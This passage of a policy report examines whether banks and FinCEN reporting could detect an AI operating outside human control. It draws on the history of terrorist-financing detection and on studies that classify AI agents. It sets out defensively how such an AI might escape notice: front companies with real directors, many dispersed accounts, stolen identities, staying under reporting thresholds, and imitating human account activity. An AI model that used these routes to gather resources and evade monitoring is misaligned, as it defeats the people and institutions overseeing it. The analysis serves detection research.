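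A report on agents could work in a similar way. Payment firms might report every agent card or hosted agent wallet that spends more than a set amount in a month. They could do so without deciding whether anything was wrong or accusing the principal of a crime. The reports would show FinCEN how much agents ordinarily spend, on what, and at what hours. Without such a baseline, it is difficult to tell whether an agent's spending is abnormal.

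The reports would be much less useful as an alarm. A payment firm can count agents that use a product made for agents, but it would miss those that use saved card numbers or self-hosted wallets. An AI outside human control would more likely be among the agents it missed. Requiring agents to register would narrow the gap, but only for agents whose principals complied.

Volume is another problem. In a comment letter to regulators, Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that the vast majority of Bank Secrecy Act reports are filed because someone crossed the $10,000 threshold, and that no data support that figure. He was arguing for a higher threshold, but one for agents would be at least as arbitrary, since there is less experience to base it on. A temporary order for a handful of payment firms would be a more modest start. Such orders cover a geographic area, but agents buy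 online from anywhere, so FinCEN would probably have to target the areas where the firms are based.

### Fewer reports, aimed at known risks

US policy is moving away from broad data collection. The October 2025 FAQ from FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks they need not record decisions not to file a SAR. It also made two other changes in emphasis. A cash transaction near $10,000 does not call for a SAR unless the bank has reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* explains that, after filing a SAR, a bank also need not separately review whether the activity has continued. This is sensible for a shop that deposits its takings every Friday, but less helpful with an AI that accumulates money slowly, because a second review months later might reveal more than the first.

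In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Banks would shift resources towards higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally take significant action only over "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction. Three bank regulators issued a matching proposal at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July.

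The comment period closed on 9 June, but the reform was still a proposal in late October. At that time, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether the reform would make supervision smarter or weaker. The final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it (K2 Integrity, 2026), so banks would not have to comply before late 2027. The rule would not change the legal grounds for filing a SAR.

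The reform could help or hinder AI monitoring. Staff who spend less time on routine filings could study new risks. But banks would have to build their risk assessments around the government's official priorities, which date from June 2021. These are corruption, cybercrime, terrorist financing, fraud, international organised crime, drug trafficking, human trafficking and smuggling, and the financing of weapons proliferation. John Hurley, the Treasury official who oversees financial intelligence, has also indicated that examiners will give weight to how well banks identify activity that matches known typologies, the official descriptions of criminal methods. A bank that looked for rogue AI would get little credit under either measure.

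The priorities may be the easiest place to start. The law requires the Treasury to update them at least every four years, yet in April 2026 FinCEN was still citing the 2021 list. The Treasury could add AI-controlled accumulation after consulting the Attorney General and other agencies, without a new act of Congress. Banks would then have a reason to study the problem, although they could still report only what the SAR rule covers.

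In November 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the customer checks as well. According to Newsroom America, the proposal would make explicit that banks may collect additional information about a company's owners where it helps them manage risk. A bank could use that freedom to ask who or what makes a company's decisions, but the proposal would not require it to.

Congress may also raise the thresholds. A Senate bill, the Streamline Act, would raise the cash-report threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and the main SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). In July 2026, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that the Treasury might raise them itself, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. The change would matter most for the smallest cases, such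 as an AI selling about $2,860 of coins at an exchange to rent one H100 chip for a month. That sale would be above today's $2,000 threshold but below the proposed $3,000 threshold.

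## How terrorist financing cases were found

Even if the law required banks to report money controlled by an AI, they would still have to notice it. Terrorist financing is the closest precedent, because terrorists are rare and dangerous, need little money and often earn it lawfully. For 25 years governments have asked banks to look for terrorist financing, so there is a record to learn from.

Financial data can help in three ways. *Flagging* means a bank's monitoring identifies a previously unsuspected person before an attack. *Supporting* means investigators use payment records to locate a known suspect or find his associates. *Tracing* means reconstructing a plot's finances afterwards. An early-warning system for rogue AI would depend on flagging, which has the weakest public record of the three against terrorism.

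### The hijackers' bank accounts

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are unusually well documented. The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, examined the hijackers' bank statements and transfer records for a monograph on terrorist financing. One of its appendices, *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, estimates that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of this went through American bank accounts over nearly two years.

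Helpers in the United Arab Emirates and Germany sent the September 11 hijackers roughly $130,000 by wire or bank transfer. The hijackers also brought cash and traveller's cheques with them, and used bank cards to draw on accounts abroad. They all opened accounts in their own names. They typically made occasional large deposits, then spent the money through small withdrawals and card payments. The plot's leader, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, was displeased about one transfer of $70,000 because he thought its size would alert the security services, but nobody reacted.

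No financial institution filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that none should have filed one, even with hindsight, because the accounts looked like those of many other customers. In 2004 the press quoted an Emirati central banker as saying that his country had told US officials about one large transfer, but the staff found no evidence that it had.

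One bank, SunTrust, did become suspicious of one of the hijackers. In June 2001 a Florida branch refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for Marwan al Shehhi because his identity documents showed different addresses and his signature did not seem to match the one on file. The bank asked its other branches to watch the account for fraud, but never considered reporting him to the government, because it had no evidence that he had done anything illegal.

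*Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the chapter on banks in the 9/11 Commission's monograph, describes two attempts after the attacks to work out what banks should look for. The FBI listed what the hijackers had in common: they came to banks in groups, gave their occupation as student, spent much of their money on flight schools and airfare, and received wire transfers from the United Arab Emirates. The Commission's staff thought this profile might catch an exact repeat of the plot, but expected the next plot to look entirely different. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the largest banks, worked with government investigators for two years to write a general profile of a terrorist operative, and concluded that it could not be done.

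The chapter explains why terrorist financing is harder for banks to detect than money laundering. A drug trafficker has to get a large amount of cash into the banking system, and a bank can see that the cash does not fit the customer's stated business, whereas a terrorist's payments usually fit. The information that would distinguish him from other customers is in intelligence files that the bank cannot read. The staff also warned that banks without workable signs of terrorist financing might fall back on religion or nationality, which would be unfair to customers and find few terrorists. With AI, the equivalent mistake would be to treat any use of an AI agent as suspicious.

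Terrorist fund-raising is no easier to spot than an attack cell. The Benevolence International Foundation, an Illinois charity, received more than $15 million in donations between 1995 and 2000, and in 2002 the US government designated it a supporter of terrorism. It remained unclear whether the charity ever funded al-Qaeda. A bank can see that a charity is sending money to a war zone, but not whether somebody there diverts part of it. Banks would have the same problem with a front company.

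Tracing the money worked much better than flagging it. An exchange house in Dubai had kept a copy of one sender's work identity card and his telephone number, which helped the FBI identify him and link him to the aliases he used for later transfers. The FBI believes it identified all the sources of the hijackers' money in the United States. It also intercepted a package that two of the hijackers had posted to the Emirates the day before the attacks, containing a debit card for an account with nearly $10,000 in it. But the trail largely ended with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, and when the staff finished their work, the US government still did not know where al-Qaeda had obtained the money.

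### Cheaper attacks in Europe

Four men bombed London's transport system in July 2005. The House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006) estimates that the attack cost under £8,000 in total, including overseas trips, equipment, rent and car hire. It found no evidence of outside funding. Mohammad Sidique Khan, who appears to have provided most of the money, had worked full-time for three years and had a reasonable credit rating, several bank accounts and a £10,000 personal loan.

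By the time of the attack, Khan had defaulted on the loan and overdrawn his accounts. Jermaine Lindsay, another of the bombers, had written cheques that bounced, and bank investigators went to his house the day after the bombings. An earlier visit might not have changed much, since the investigators would presumably have asked only about the cheques. As at SunTrust, the bank had noticed a problem, but banks see similar problems every day from customers who are dishonest or short of money.

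Financial trouble and hurried borrowing also appear in more recent cases. Reimer and Redhead (2021) studied attackers in Europe who had planned and carried out their attacks largely on their own initiative. Their report, *A New Normal*, was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Four of their cases show what banks and payment firms could have seen.

| Attack | Some known sources of money | Financial activity beforehand |
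|---|---|---|
| Paris, January 2015 | A €6,000 consumer loan obtained with false documents; drug dealing and counterfeit goods | Several loan applications in a short period |
| Nice, July 2016 | Sale of the attacker's car for €3,000 | Four cash withdrawals of around €2,000, followed by an overdraft and refusals at cash machines |
| Manchester, May 2017 | A student loan and state benefits paid into the bomber's mother's account | Large cash withdrawals; a request to a friend to help send £1,200 to a company in China |
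| Lyon, May 2019 | Earnings from teaching IT online | Credit card purchases of bomb components from Amazon |

Reimer and Redhead call such last-minute changes "burst activity". The changes are visible in financial records but have many innocent causes. A customer who applies for several loans or withdraws his savings may have lost his job or be about to move abroad. In the Lyon case the purchases were more revealing, but a bank sees only the shop and the amount of an ordinary card payment, not the items bought.

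### What studies of many plots found

Famous attacks may not be typical, so studies of many plots are a better guide to how terrorists obtain money. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) examined 40 cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Oftedal, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, started from a list of 123 plots by 110 cells and kept only the 49 best-documented plots, which were the work of these 40 cells. Each plot had a known perpetrator, an identified target and solid evidence such as bomb materials. She searched court documents and media reports for details of the cells' income, transfers and spending.

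About three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Half cost between $1,000 and $10,000, three cost less than $100, and only three cost more than $20,000. These estimates leave out the plotters' living expenses and, for plots that the authorities stopped, any money the cell had yet to spend.

The most common source of money was the plotters' own salaries, benefits and savings, which 58% of the cells used. Theft and robbery helped fund 28% of the cells, and illicit trade in goods such as drugs, cars and weapons helped fund the same share. Only a quarter had support from an international terrorist organisation, including some cells for which Oftedal inferred the funding from other links. Islamic charities, a long-standing concern of governments, contributed to two cells.

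Nineteen cells financed themselves entirely, through lawful work, crime or both. The share that did so rose from none in 1994 to 2001 to 44% in 2002 to 2007 and 61% in 2008 to 2013. Oftedal suggests that tighter financial controls after September 2001 may have cut off money from abroad, though she notes that the correlation doesn't prove this. If she is right, the controls reduced foreign funding but left banks with self-financing, which is harder to detect.

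The self-financed cells were also more likely to carry out their attacks. Ten of 19 did so (53%), compared with four of the 19 cells that had some outside support (21%). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Self-financed plots also tended to be smaller and simpler, which would have made them harder to detect however they were financed. Still, the result fits Oftedal's explanation that such cells have no financial connection to known terrorists, which would also be true of an AI that earned its own money.

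Her study is less informative about how often banks help stop plots. If a bank's report led police to arrest someone early, there might be no identified target or bomb materials, and the sample would then exclude the case.

Two RUSI studies reach different conclusions about flagging suspicious customers. *Lone-Actor and Small Cell Terrorist Attacks* (2017) looked at 63 plots in Britain and France since 2000 and found that the plotters' financial behaviour was often indistinguishable from that of lawful customers. It recommended that financial intelligence units give banks the names of people the security services had already identified by other means, so that the banks could monitor them more closely.

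Reimer and Redhead are more hopeful about detection before an attack. They reviewed 106 completed and foiled plots in 14 countries between January 2015 and November 2020, using mostly press reports, and interviewed 37 researchers, officials and bank compliance staff. In 40% of the cases the main weapon was a knife or other blade, which leaves little or no financial trace. Bombs, the main weapon in 20%, require more preparation and purchases. Reimer and Redhead argue that many banks do not monitor transactions in enough detail to find these traces and get too little guidance from governments. Even good intelligence from a bank may not reach the investigators who need it. They suggest that banks and security services share information faster, so that each can add what it knows.

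Reimer and Redhead's cases show that some attackers left financial traces, but not how many innocent customers left the same traces. A bank would need to know that before it could rely on the traces as an alarm. Reimer and Redhead also say that the public data were too limited to count how often attackers used each source of money.

Other organisations have tried to identify warning signs. According to Comsure's *Counter-Terrorist Financing Project* (2019), the Egmont Group produced a set of indicators after examining more than 120 incidents involving lone attackers and small cells. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) gives more recent signs. *New FATF Insights on Terrorist Financing*, a notice from the Cayman Islands' financial regulator (CIMA), lists several of them, including a change in a customer's lifestyle or online presence, questions about transaction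 thresholds, and certain account activity by people aged 17 to 26. Some of these signs could apply to a large share of a bank's student customers.

The same update suggests that the problem is getting harder. FATF found that self-financed cells were playing a larger role and that lone individuals, often young, were a growing threat. Nearly 70% of the jurisdictions assessed had significant shortcomings in dealing with terrorist financing, according to *FATF Releases Major Update on Terrorist Financing Risks*, a summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board.

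Payment methods have also changed. Oftedal found no cell that used virtual currencies, and Reimer and Redhead found only a few attackers who did. By contrast, Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Use of Hybrid Threat Finance Networks* (2026) describes financiers who deliberately combine ordinary financial channels with digital assets, which makes funds harder to trace.

### When investigators already had a name

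The strongest case for financial intelligence comes from investigations that began with a known suspect. Before September 2001, the US government had reason to believe that two future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, were al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small banks in New Jersey and paid for hotel rooms with their debit cards. The 9/11 Commission staff concluded that the FBI could have found them through these accounts if it had known where they banked and obtained the records quickly.

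The records might also have led to other hijackers. On 27 August, al Hazmi used his card to buy tickets for himself and his brother on the flight they later helped to hijack. Two more hijackers had opened accounts at the same banks at the same times as he did, and had given the same addresses. These four and al Mihdhar were the five men who hijacked Flight 77. None of their payments looked suspicious, but together they linked the group to a name the government already had.

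Before the September 11 attacks, an investigator would have had to contact thousands of banks one by one, because Section 314(a) requests, which reach them all at once, did not yet exist. When the staff wrote, banks had two weeks to answer a routine request and sometimes only two days in an emergency. Even if such requests had existed in 2001, a routine one sent on 27 August would have been due back on 10 September, the day before the attacks, and the FBI would still have needed a subpoena to see the transactions themselves.

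The new powers produced some results. In one terrorism investigation, agents had found two bank accounts by conventional means. A section 314(a) request turned up 19 more. The FBI also built a network of contacts at financial firms that it could reach at any hour. According to the monograph, rapid tracking helped the bureau locate terrorist operatives in a foreign country and prevent attacks there on several occasions. It also helped clear people investigators had wrongly suspected. The founder of the FBI's terrorist financing section said the bureau would now find al Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, and the monograph does not name the foreign plots, so it is hard to judge how much the financial data contributed.

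Cross-border payment data have also helped in Europe. The US Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program collects data from SWIFT, a network that banks use to send one another payment messages. Citing the Treasury, Oftedal lists five European cells or plots that the programme helped to prevent or investigate. They include the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005, where any help came after people had died. The authorities stopped two others on the list, the 2006 plan to blow up airliners with liquid explosives and the Sauerland Cell's plans in Germany in 2007. The list does not show whether payment data provided the first lead in either case.

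Public examples of a bank alert that first exposed a plot are hard to find. Secrecy may be part of the reason. The 9/11 Commission staff wrote that the public almost never sees how investigators follow money to identify terrorists. The lack of published cases therefore does not prove that flagging never works, but the designer of an AI monitor cannot assume a success rate based on undisclosed cases. The best available comparison may be American tax investigators, who usually find a filing on their main subject but seldom open a case because of one.

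### The dispute over whether it works

Researchers and former officials disagree about what this monitoring has achieved. On 23 September 2001, before the first air strikes on the Taliban, President George W. Bush signed an order against al-Qaeda's finances and called money the lifeblood of terrorism. In *Don’t Follow the Money* (2017), Peter Neumann, who studies radicalisation at King's College London, argued that the war on terrorist financing that began with that order had failed. In his view, it had burdened business and hampered humanitarian aid, and there was "no evidence that it has ever thwarted a terrorist campaign". He wanted governments to shift their attention away from the financial sector.

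*Don't Follow the Money*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supported his view. It argued that terrorism is cheap and that monitoring does not improve security but costs financial firms billions of dollars, which they pass on to customers and shareholders.

Levitt and Bauer (2017), in *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism?*, called Neumann's recommendation bad advice. In another reply, which appears in the American Security Project's *ASP Senior Adjunct Fellow Danielle Camner Lindholm in Foreign Affairs*, Lindholm and her co-writer accepted that financial tools cannot defeat terrorism alone, but said governments never meant them to. They thought Neumann underestimated how much financial intelligence helps to detect, analyse and dismantle networks.

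Neumann and his critics are partly judging different things. He asks whether financial measures have stopped a terrorist campaign, while they count the help that payment records give to investigators who have other sources. Both could be right, because records can help the FBI find a suspect's associates even if they don't help a bank recognise the suspect in the first place.

Another aim is to cut off terrorists' money, which does not require anyone to recognise a terrorist. In Bocconi University's *Choking Local Funding Prevents Terrorism*, the economist Nicola Limodio argues that terrorists struggle to move money and so depend on local funds, which is a reason to restrict their access to those funds. Oftedal's findings offer some support, since almost a third of the cells she studied had trouble raising enough money, even for cheap plots. But restricting one source may not work for long.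 In *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal found that funding patterns stayed fairly stable after the rise of Islamic State, but that more plots received money from abroad.

Monitoring may also deter people. The 9/11 Commission staff thought that it forced terrorists' supporters to raise money in secret, at greater cost and risk, although nobody could measure the effect. An AI might not respond to these risks the way people do, but the people who could help it by lending a name or a company would still have something to lose.

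### How far the comparison with AI holds

The hijackers' accounts closely resemble the front company case and some cases of overstepping agents. In each, the customer is real, the documents are genuine and each payment has an ordinary explanation. For dispersed accounts, the SunTrust alert may be the better parallel. A bank might notice a false identity, treat it as routine fraud and close the account without learning that an AI was behind it. That would protect the bank but leave the AI's other accounts open.

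An AI that rents its own hardware must keep paying for longer than a terrorist cell. A server with eight H100 chips rents for $22,900 a month, so $10,000, more than most of the plots in Oftedal's study cost, would cover about 13 days. Renting that server for 20 months, about as long as the first September 11 hijackers were in the United States, would cost $458,000, roughly as much as their whole plot. The AI's payments would also be regular, whereas many attackers bought what they needed in a few weeks.

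Regular payments leave more time to act. A SAR that a bank files 74 days after a payment, as in the earlier example, is too late to stop an attack two weeks after the payment, but it could still help against an AI that has rented a server for three months and is still renting it. But more time does not make the payments look more suspicious. The hijackers used American banks for well over a year, and no bank reported them.

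The comparison is least encouraging for name searches. The search for al Mihdhar could have worked because the government knew his name and he banked under it. A rogue AI has no passport or date of birth, and investigators would have no list of known associates to start from. If it uses a stolen identity, a search for that name may lead only to the victim.

Someone else would therefore have to supply the first lead. In the OpenAI and ROME incidents, that lead came from the developer's side. If an AI company discovered that a model had escaped, it might be able to give investigators a wallet address or the login for a rented server. Investigators could then look for connected accounts and human helpers, much as the FBI could have done with al Hazmi's debit card.

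Researchers can give AI agents real money in a controlled test, as Bottleneck Labs did, and study the payments, whereas the New York banks that tried to profile terrorists could only look back at past plots. The test payments could show which signals are worth trying on real accounts. But the agents might behave differently without supervision, and a monitor trained on one model's payment patterns might fail with the next model, just as the FBI's profile of the hijackers might have caught only a repeat of the same plot.

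## Signals in bank and card accounts

To find a rogue AI among its customers, a bank has to determine whether software is operating an account, whether that software is an AI agent, and whether the agent is outside its principal's control.

Suppose a bakery's payroll program pays the staff on the 28th of each month. The program operates the account by fixed rules, without AI. If the owner also lets an AI agent choose suppliers and order flour, an agent is operating the account lawfully. The agent is outside her control only if it buys things she has not authorised or she can no longer stop it. Mao and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomous agents from trading programs with fixed rules and from tools that wait for a person to confirm each transaction.

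Most signals available to a bank can show only that software is operating the account, which is common and usually harmless. Cloudflare, an internet company, estimates that bots make about 57% of web requests (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions*, 2026). *Money laundering and terrorist financing indicators*, guidance from Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, describes red flags as departures from what a firm expects of a particular client, and warns that a single red flag may not look suspicious.

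### Timing

Banks, card networks and payment processors record the time of each payment, and banks also record logins. Activity at all hours, payments at regular intervals and very fast reactions, such as forwarding money within seconds of its arrival, might each suggest that software is operating the account.

Many innocent customers' accounts show the same patterns. A nurse on night shifts shops at 4 a.m., standing orders and subscriptions are paid at regular intervals, and some firms have their bank automatically move the day's takings into a savings account.

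*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared visits to a test shopping site by 12 people, by AI agents and by simple scripts. The median visit lasted 39 seconds for people, 44 for AI agents and 4 for scripts, so visit length distinguished scripts from the other two but hardly separated agents from people. Agents paused longer between requests (3.2 seconds, against 0.6 for people), presumably while the model computed the next step. Xu and Li consider such timings unreliable because they are easy to alter.

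In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on timing alone. It labelled 86% of visits correctly overall but was poor at identifying human visitors, with an F1 score of 0.54. An F1 score of 1 means no missed cases or false alarms, and both lower the score. The study measured timing in seconds within a web visit, and a bank statement with one or two payments a day contains far less detail.

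### Typing, pointer movement and devices

A bank can run a script on its website that records a customer's typing, scrolling and pointer movement, and reads traits of the browser and device, such as screen size and fonts. When the customer buys something online with a card, the retailer or its security contractor holds these data, and the bank normally gets only the payment.

Cloudflare is one such contractor. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters describe its system for monitoring behaviour throughout a browsing session and say that the company sees traffic to more than 20% of the web. It may therefore know more than any bank about how agents shop. But an agent that pays through an application programming interface produces no typing or pointer movement to record.

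Two more studies tested how well such data identify AI agents. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had agents and students book a flight, shop and post on a forum on a purpose-built website. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, by Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), examined only technical traits, not behaviour.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 AI agents with 1,000 trials each; 56 students | F1 of 0.9994 from behaviour, 0.82 from browser traits, 1.0 from both |
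| Kang and colleagues | 6 AI agents; 3 web crawlers; 30 people | 100% accuracy from behaviour for agents and people |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 AI agents; browser automation tools; the researchers' own browsers | 99.3% accuracy from all technical traits, 59.6% from internet address data alone |
| Xu and Li | 720 visits by 12 people, AI agents and scripts | 95.8% accuracy on average across four classifiers |

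Agents behaved very differently from people in the tests by Wang and colleagues. People moved the pointer continuously, while an agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Some agents pasted in whole blocks of text, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. But people who use password managers also paste text, and blind customers may navigate without a pointer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on AI use in surveys, participants who had turned off JavaScript in their browsers showed no pointer movement either.

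The near-perfect scores come from tests on small groups of people. Xu and Li's classifiers correctly classified all the human visits in the test set, but there were only 24, from four participants. Even if the visits were independent, no errors in 24 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 12%. Wang and colleagues tested on roughly 110 human sessions, all by students. No errors in 110 would be compatible with a rate of nearly 3%, which is high for a bank with millions of customers.

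Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier also did worse on a task missing from its training data, with F1 falling to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought F1 back to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores include errors in telling one agent from another, so they do not measure how many people the classifier would mistake for agents. All the agents in the test had also appeared in the training data.

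Distinguishing AI agents from scripts was harder than distinguishing software from people. In Xu and Li's study, the classifiers' only errors were between scripts and agents, and two of the four classifiers labelled about 13% of script visits as agents. Xu and Li also tested visitors directly by asking them to read a long passage and answer a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple text-processing scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A bank could use such a test to check whether a language model was involved, but the test would not distinguish a rogue agent from a lawful one.

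None of the four studies tested whether an agent had escaped its principal's control.

### Spending and income

An AI has no living expenses, so an account it runs for itself might show little spending on food, housing or travel and a lot on software and computing. For card payments, the issuing bank can check this using each merchant's category code, but for ordinary transfers it may have only the payee's name.

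A lack of spending on groceries and rent could plausibly be a sign that an AI is running an account, but there is little evidence for this, and the studies of AI agents did not test it. Almost any business account also lacks such spending, and so might a programmer's second account for freelance work or the only account of a student who lives with her parents.

An AI that earned money online might also receive many small payments from strangers, but so might tutors, craft sellers and parents collecting money for a school trip. Marketplaces and payment processors often combine these payments into one weekly payout, so the seller's bank may not see them separately, in which case the processor has the useful data.

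Banks use similar patterns to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Singapore bank OCBC that combines 280 measures of each customer, including the number of different senders and recipients, the ratio of money in to money out, and sudden increases in activity. Most of the measures come from transactions, and only 16 concern devices, sessions or channels. Analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% of alerts from the older rules.

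Zhang and colleagues stress that no single measure is enough to identify a mule. The model could learn useful combinations of measures because the bank had 1,680 known mules to train it on, identified through police seizure orders or its own investigations. No bank has a similar set of accounts run by rogue AIs. Spending and income, unlike typing speed, also don't show whether software is operating the account, since a human freelancer could have the same pattern.

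### Links between accounts

If an AI ran dispersed accounts, each might look ordinary while several shared a device, an address or a payee. A bank can look for these links among its own customers. A financial intelligence unit can sometimes find links beyond a single bank's customers. Canada's FINTRAC, for example, uses the internet addresses, email addresses and account numbers in suspicious transaction reports.

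The evidence from money mules is encouraging. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) used data on 94,063 accounts at Indian banks, 2.6% of which belonged to confirmed mules. Its model followed connections through shared payees and payers, addresses and postal codes. In the test group, it found 337 of 373 mules and raised 68 false alarms among 13,737 other accounts, a rate of 0.5%. Of the models that looked at each account separately, the one with the best F1 score found 222 mules and raised 58 false alarms. Ahmad and Deodhar think the links and the order of transactions most likely explain the difference. However, among the 100 accounts that each model ranked as most suspicious, the models without links did at least as well.

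This method also depends on past cases. Ahmad and Deodhar's model counted every account that was not a confirmed mule as innocent, so it would have learned to classify any undetected ring as normal. Any existing rings run by rogue AI would all be undetected, so a model trained this way would classify them as normal too.

Families, flatmates and the clients of one accountant share addresses or devices too. Lawful AI agents could create more false links between accounts, because many customers' agents may run on the same provider's servers. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reached their sites through the same network and with the same unusual screen size. A bank that treated such traits as evidence of a common owner might link thousands of strangers who used the same product. Even a genuine link shows only that one party may control several accounts, and that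 party could be a human fraudster.

### Answers to a bank's questions

A bank can also contact the customer and assess the reply. It then has the text or recording of the reply, any supporting documents and the time the customer took to respond.

Asking whether an AI is operating the account might sometimes work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* tested browser agents on surveys that asked which AI tools the respondent had used. Anthropic's Claude agent correctly named itself 33 times, named ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. But these agents had no reason to hide, and a truthful "yes" would not distinguish a rogue agent from a lawful one.

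The style of a reply is less useful, because people also use language models to write. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they used language models for open-ended answers. Customers who write in a second language may well use them to answer letters from their bank. A telephone call or a visit to a branch would show that a person exists, but not that the person makes the decisions.

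The bank could instead ask the principal to pause the agent, then check that the payments stop. This would directly test whether the principal controls the agent. It might expose an overstepping agent that its owner could no longer stop, but not a director who could stop the agent and never chose to.

### A licensed agent and a front company

Two hypothetical small companies sell translated subtitles online. Each has a human director and an AI agent that does the work and pays the bills. Each takes in $9,000 a month from about 300 customers, spends $2,860 renting one H100 chip and $1,140 on software and fees, and has $5,000 left. One is a licensed business whose director reads the agent's weekly report and sometimes overrules the agent. The other is a front company run by the AI, and its director approves everything unread.

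| Signal | What the bank would see at both companies | Possible difference at the front company |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Payments day and night | None |
| Session behaviour | Logins typical of an AI agent | None |
| Spending | Computing and software, no food or rent | The $5,000 may go on more computing |
| Income | Many small payers, or one weekly payout | None |
| Links | A device or network shared with other users of the same agent | Links to other companies, if the AI runs several |
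| Answers | A real director with genuine documents | The director may know less about the business |

The most promising difference is how the $5,000 is used. The owner of the licensed business might take it as pay, while the AI might spend part of it on renting another chip and save the remaining $2,140. But founders often reinvest their profits, especially in a company's early years.

The director's answers might help identify a front company if he could not explain why it had changed supplier. FINTRAC's *Guideline 2* (2003) lists incomplete answers, a reluctance to visit the branch and accounts unlike those of similar businesses among its warning signs. But an investor who lets staff run a lawful company might answer just as vaguely, and the front company's accounts would look much like those of its honest competitor.

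To tell the two companies apart, the bank would need to know what the director had told the agent to do and whether the agent had obeyed. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a similar check for web traffic, in which the company keeps a directory of known bots and agents that lose their verified status if they do not behave as expected. This works when an agent has been identified and its proper behaviour is known, but the front company's bank would have neither piece of information.

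### Whether an AI could learn to look ordinary

The main objection to behavioural signals is that a capable AI could learn to imitate a person. Wang and colleagues expect the gap between agents and people to narrow, and one agent they tested changed how it entered text when instructed to. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

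Kang and colleagues reply that imitation is difficult because it has to be consistent in several respects at once, from behaviour on the page to the technical details of the connection. They did not test this, but Fayolle and colleagues found some support for it. Several of the tools they studied had settings meant to disguise automation, but these often introduced inconsistencies that made the tools easier to recognise. Agents are also more expensive to run than simple scripts, though Fayolle and colleagues expect that difference to shrink.

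Working at a human pace would slow an AI down, and a server with eight H100 chips costs about $31 an hour at list prices whether or not the AI is earning money. However, an AI that could work on several things at once might lose little by being slow on any one account.

Imitating normal account activity should be hardest when an AI spreads its money across many accounts, because the imitation must hold in all of them. If each of forty accounts had an independent 2% chance of being detected in a given month, there would be a 55% chance that at least one was. But the chances may not be independent, because if the same AI runs all the accounts, a disguise that works for one may work for the others.

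A rogue AI using a front company would not need to impersonate anyone, because the bank expects software to operate the company's account and a real person answers the phone.

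## The detection record against card-testing bots and account farms

Payment firms have fought criminals' software for years and say they now catch nearly all attacks of some types. Whether the same tools would catch a rogue AI depends on why they work against criminals' software.

### Card testing

Criminals use card testing to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Someone who buys a list of stolen numbers doesn't know which cards the banks have cancelled, so his program attempts a tiny payment with each card or saves it on a shop's website. He then sells or uses the numbers that go through. The shop may receive thousands or even millions of attempts and pay a fee on each transaction. According to Stripe, this can bankrupt a small merchant within hours.

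Stripe faced a surge of card-testing attacks between February and August 2022. At the peak, its fraud-prevention product, Radar, blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. The company capped the number of requests its systems would accept in a short period, which alone stopped nearly 40 million card-testing transactions that year. It also cut the time needed to launch an updated model from a day or two to an hour, and built a new model to judge individual transactions. By Stripe's count, half as many attacks got through as before, and the share of legitimate payments it mistook for fraud did not rise. Its current defences also include CAPTCHAs, according to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*.

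In May 2025 Stripe announced its Payments Foundation Model, which it had trained on tens of billions of transactions for general use across its products. Stripe said its older models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and that the new one raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, gives the detection rates as 59% before and 97% after. The model assesses each payment using recent activity involving the same buyer, card, device and merchant.

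These are Stripe's own figures for a product it sells, and it did not publish a false positive rate with the announcement. Stripe can also count only the attacks it eventually recognised, so an attack that nobody noticed would not lower the 97%.

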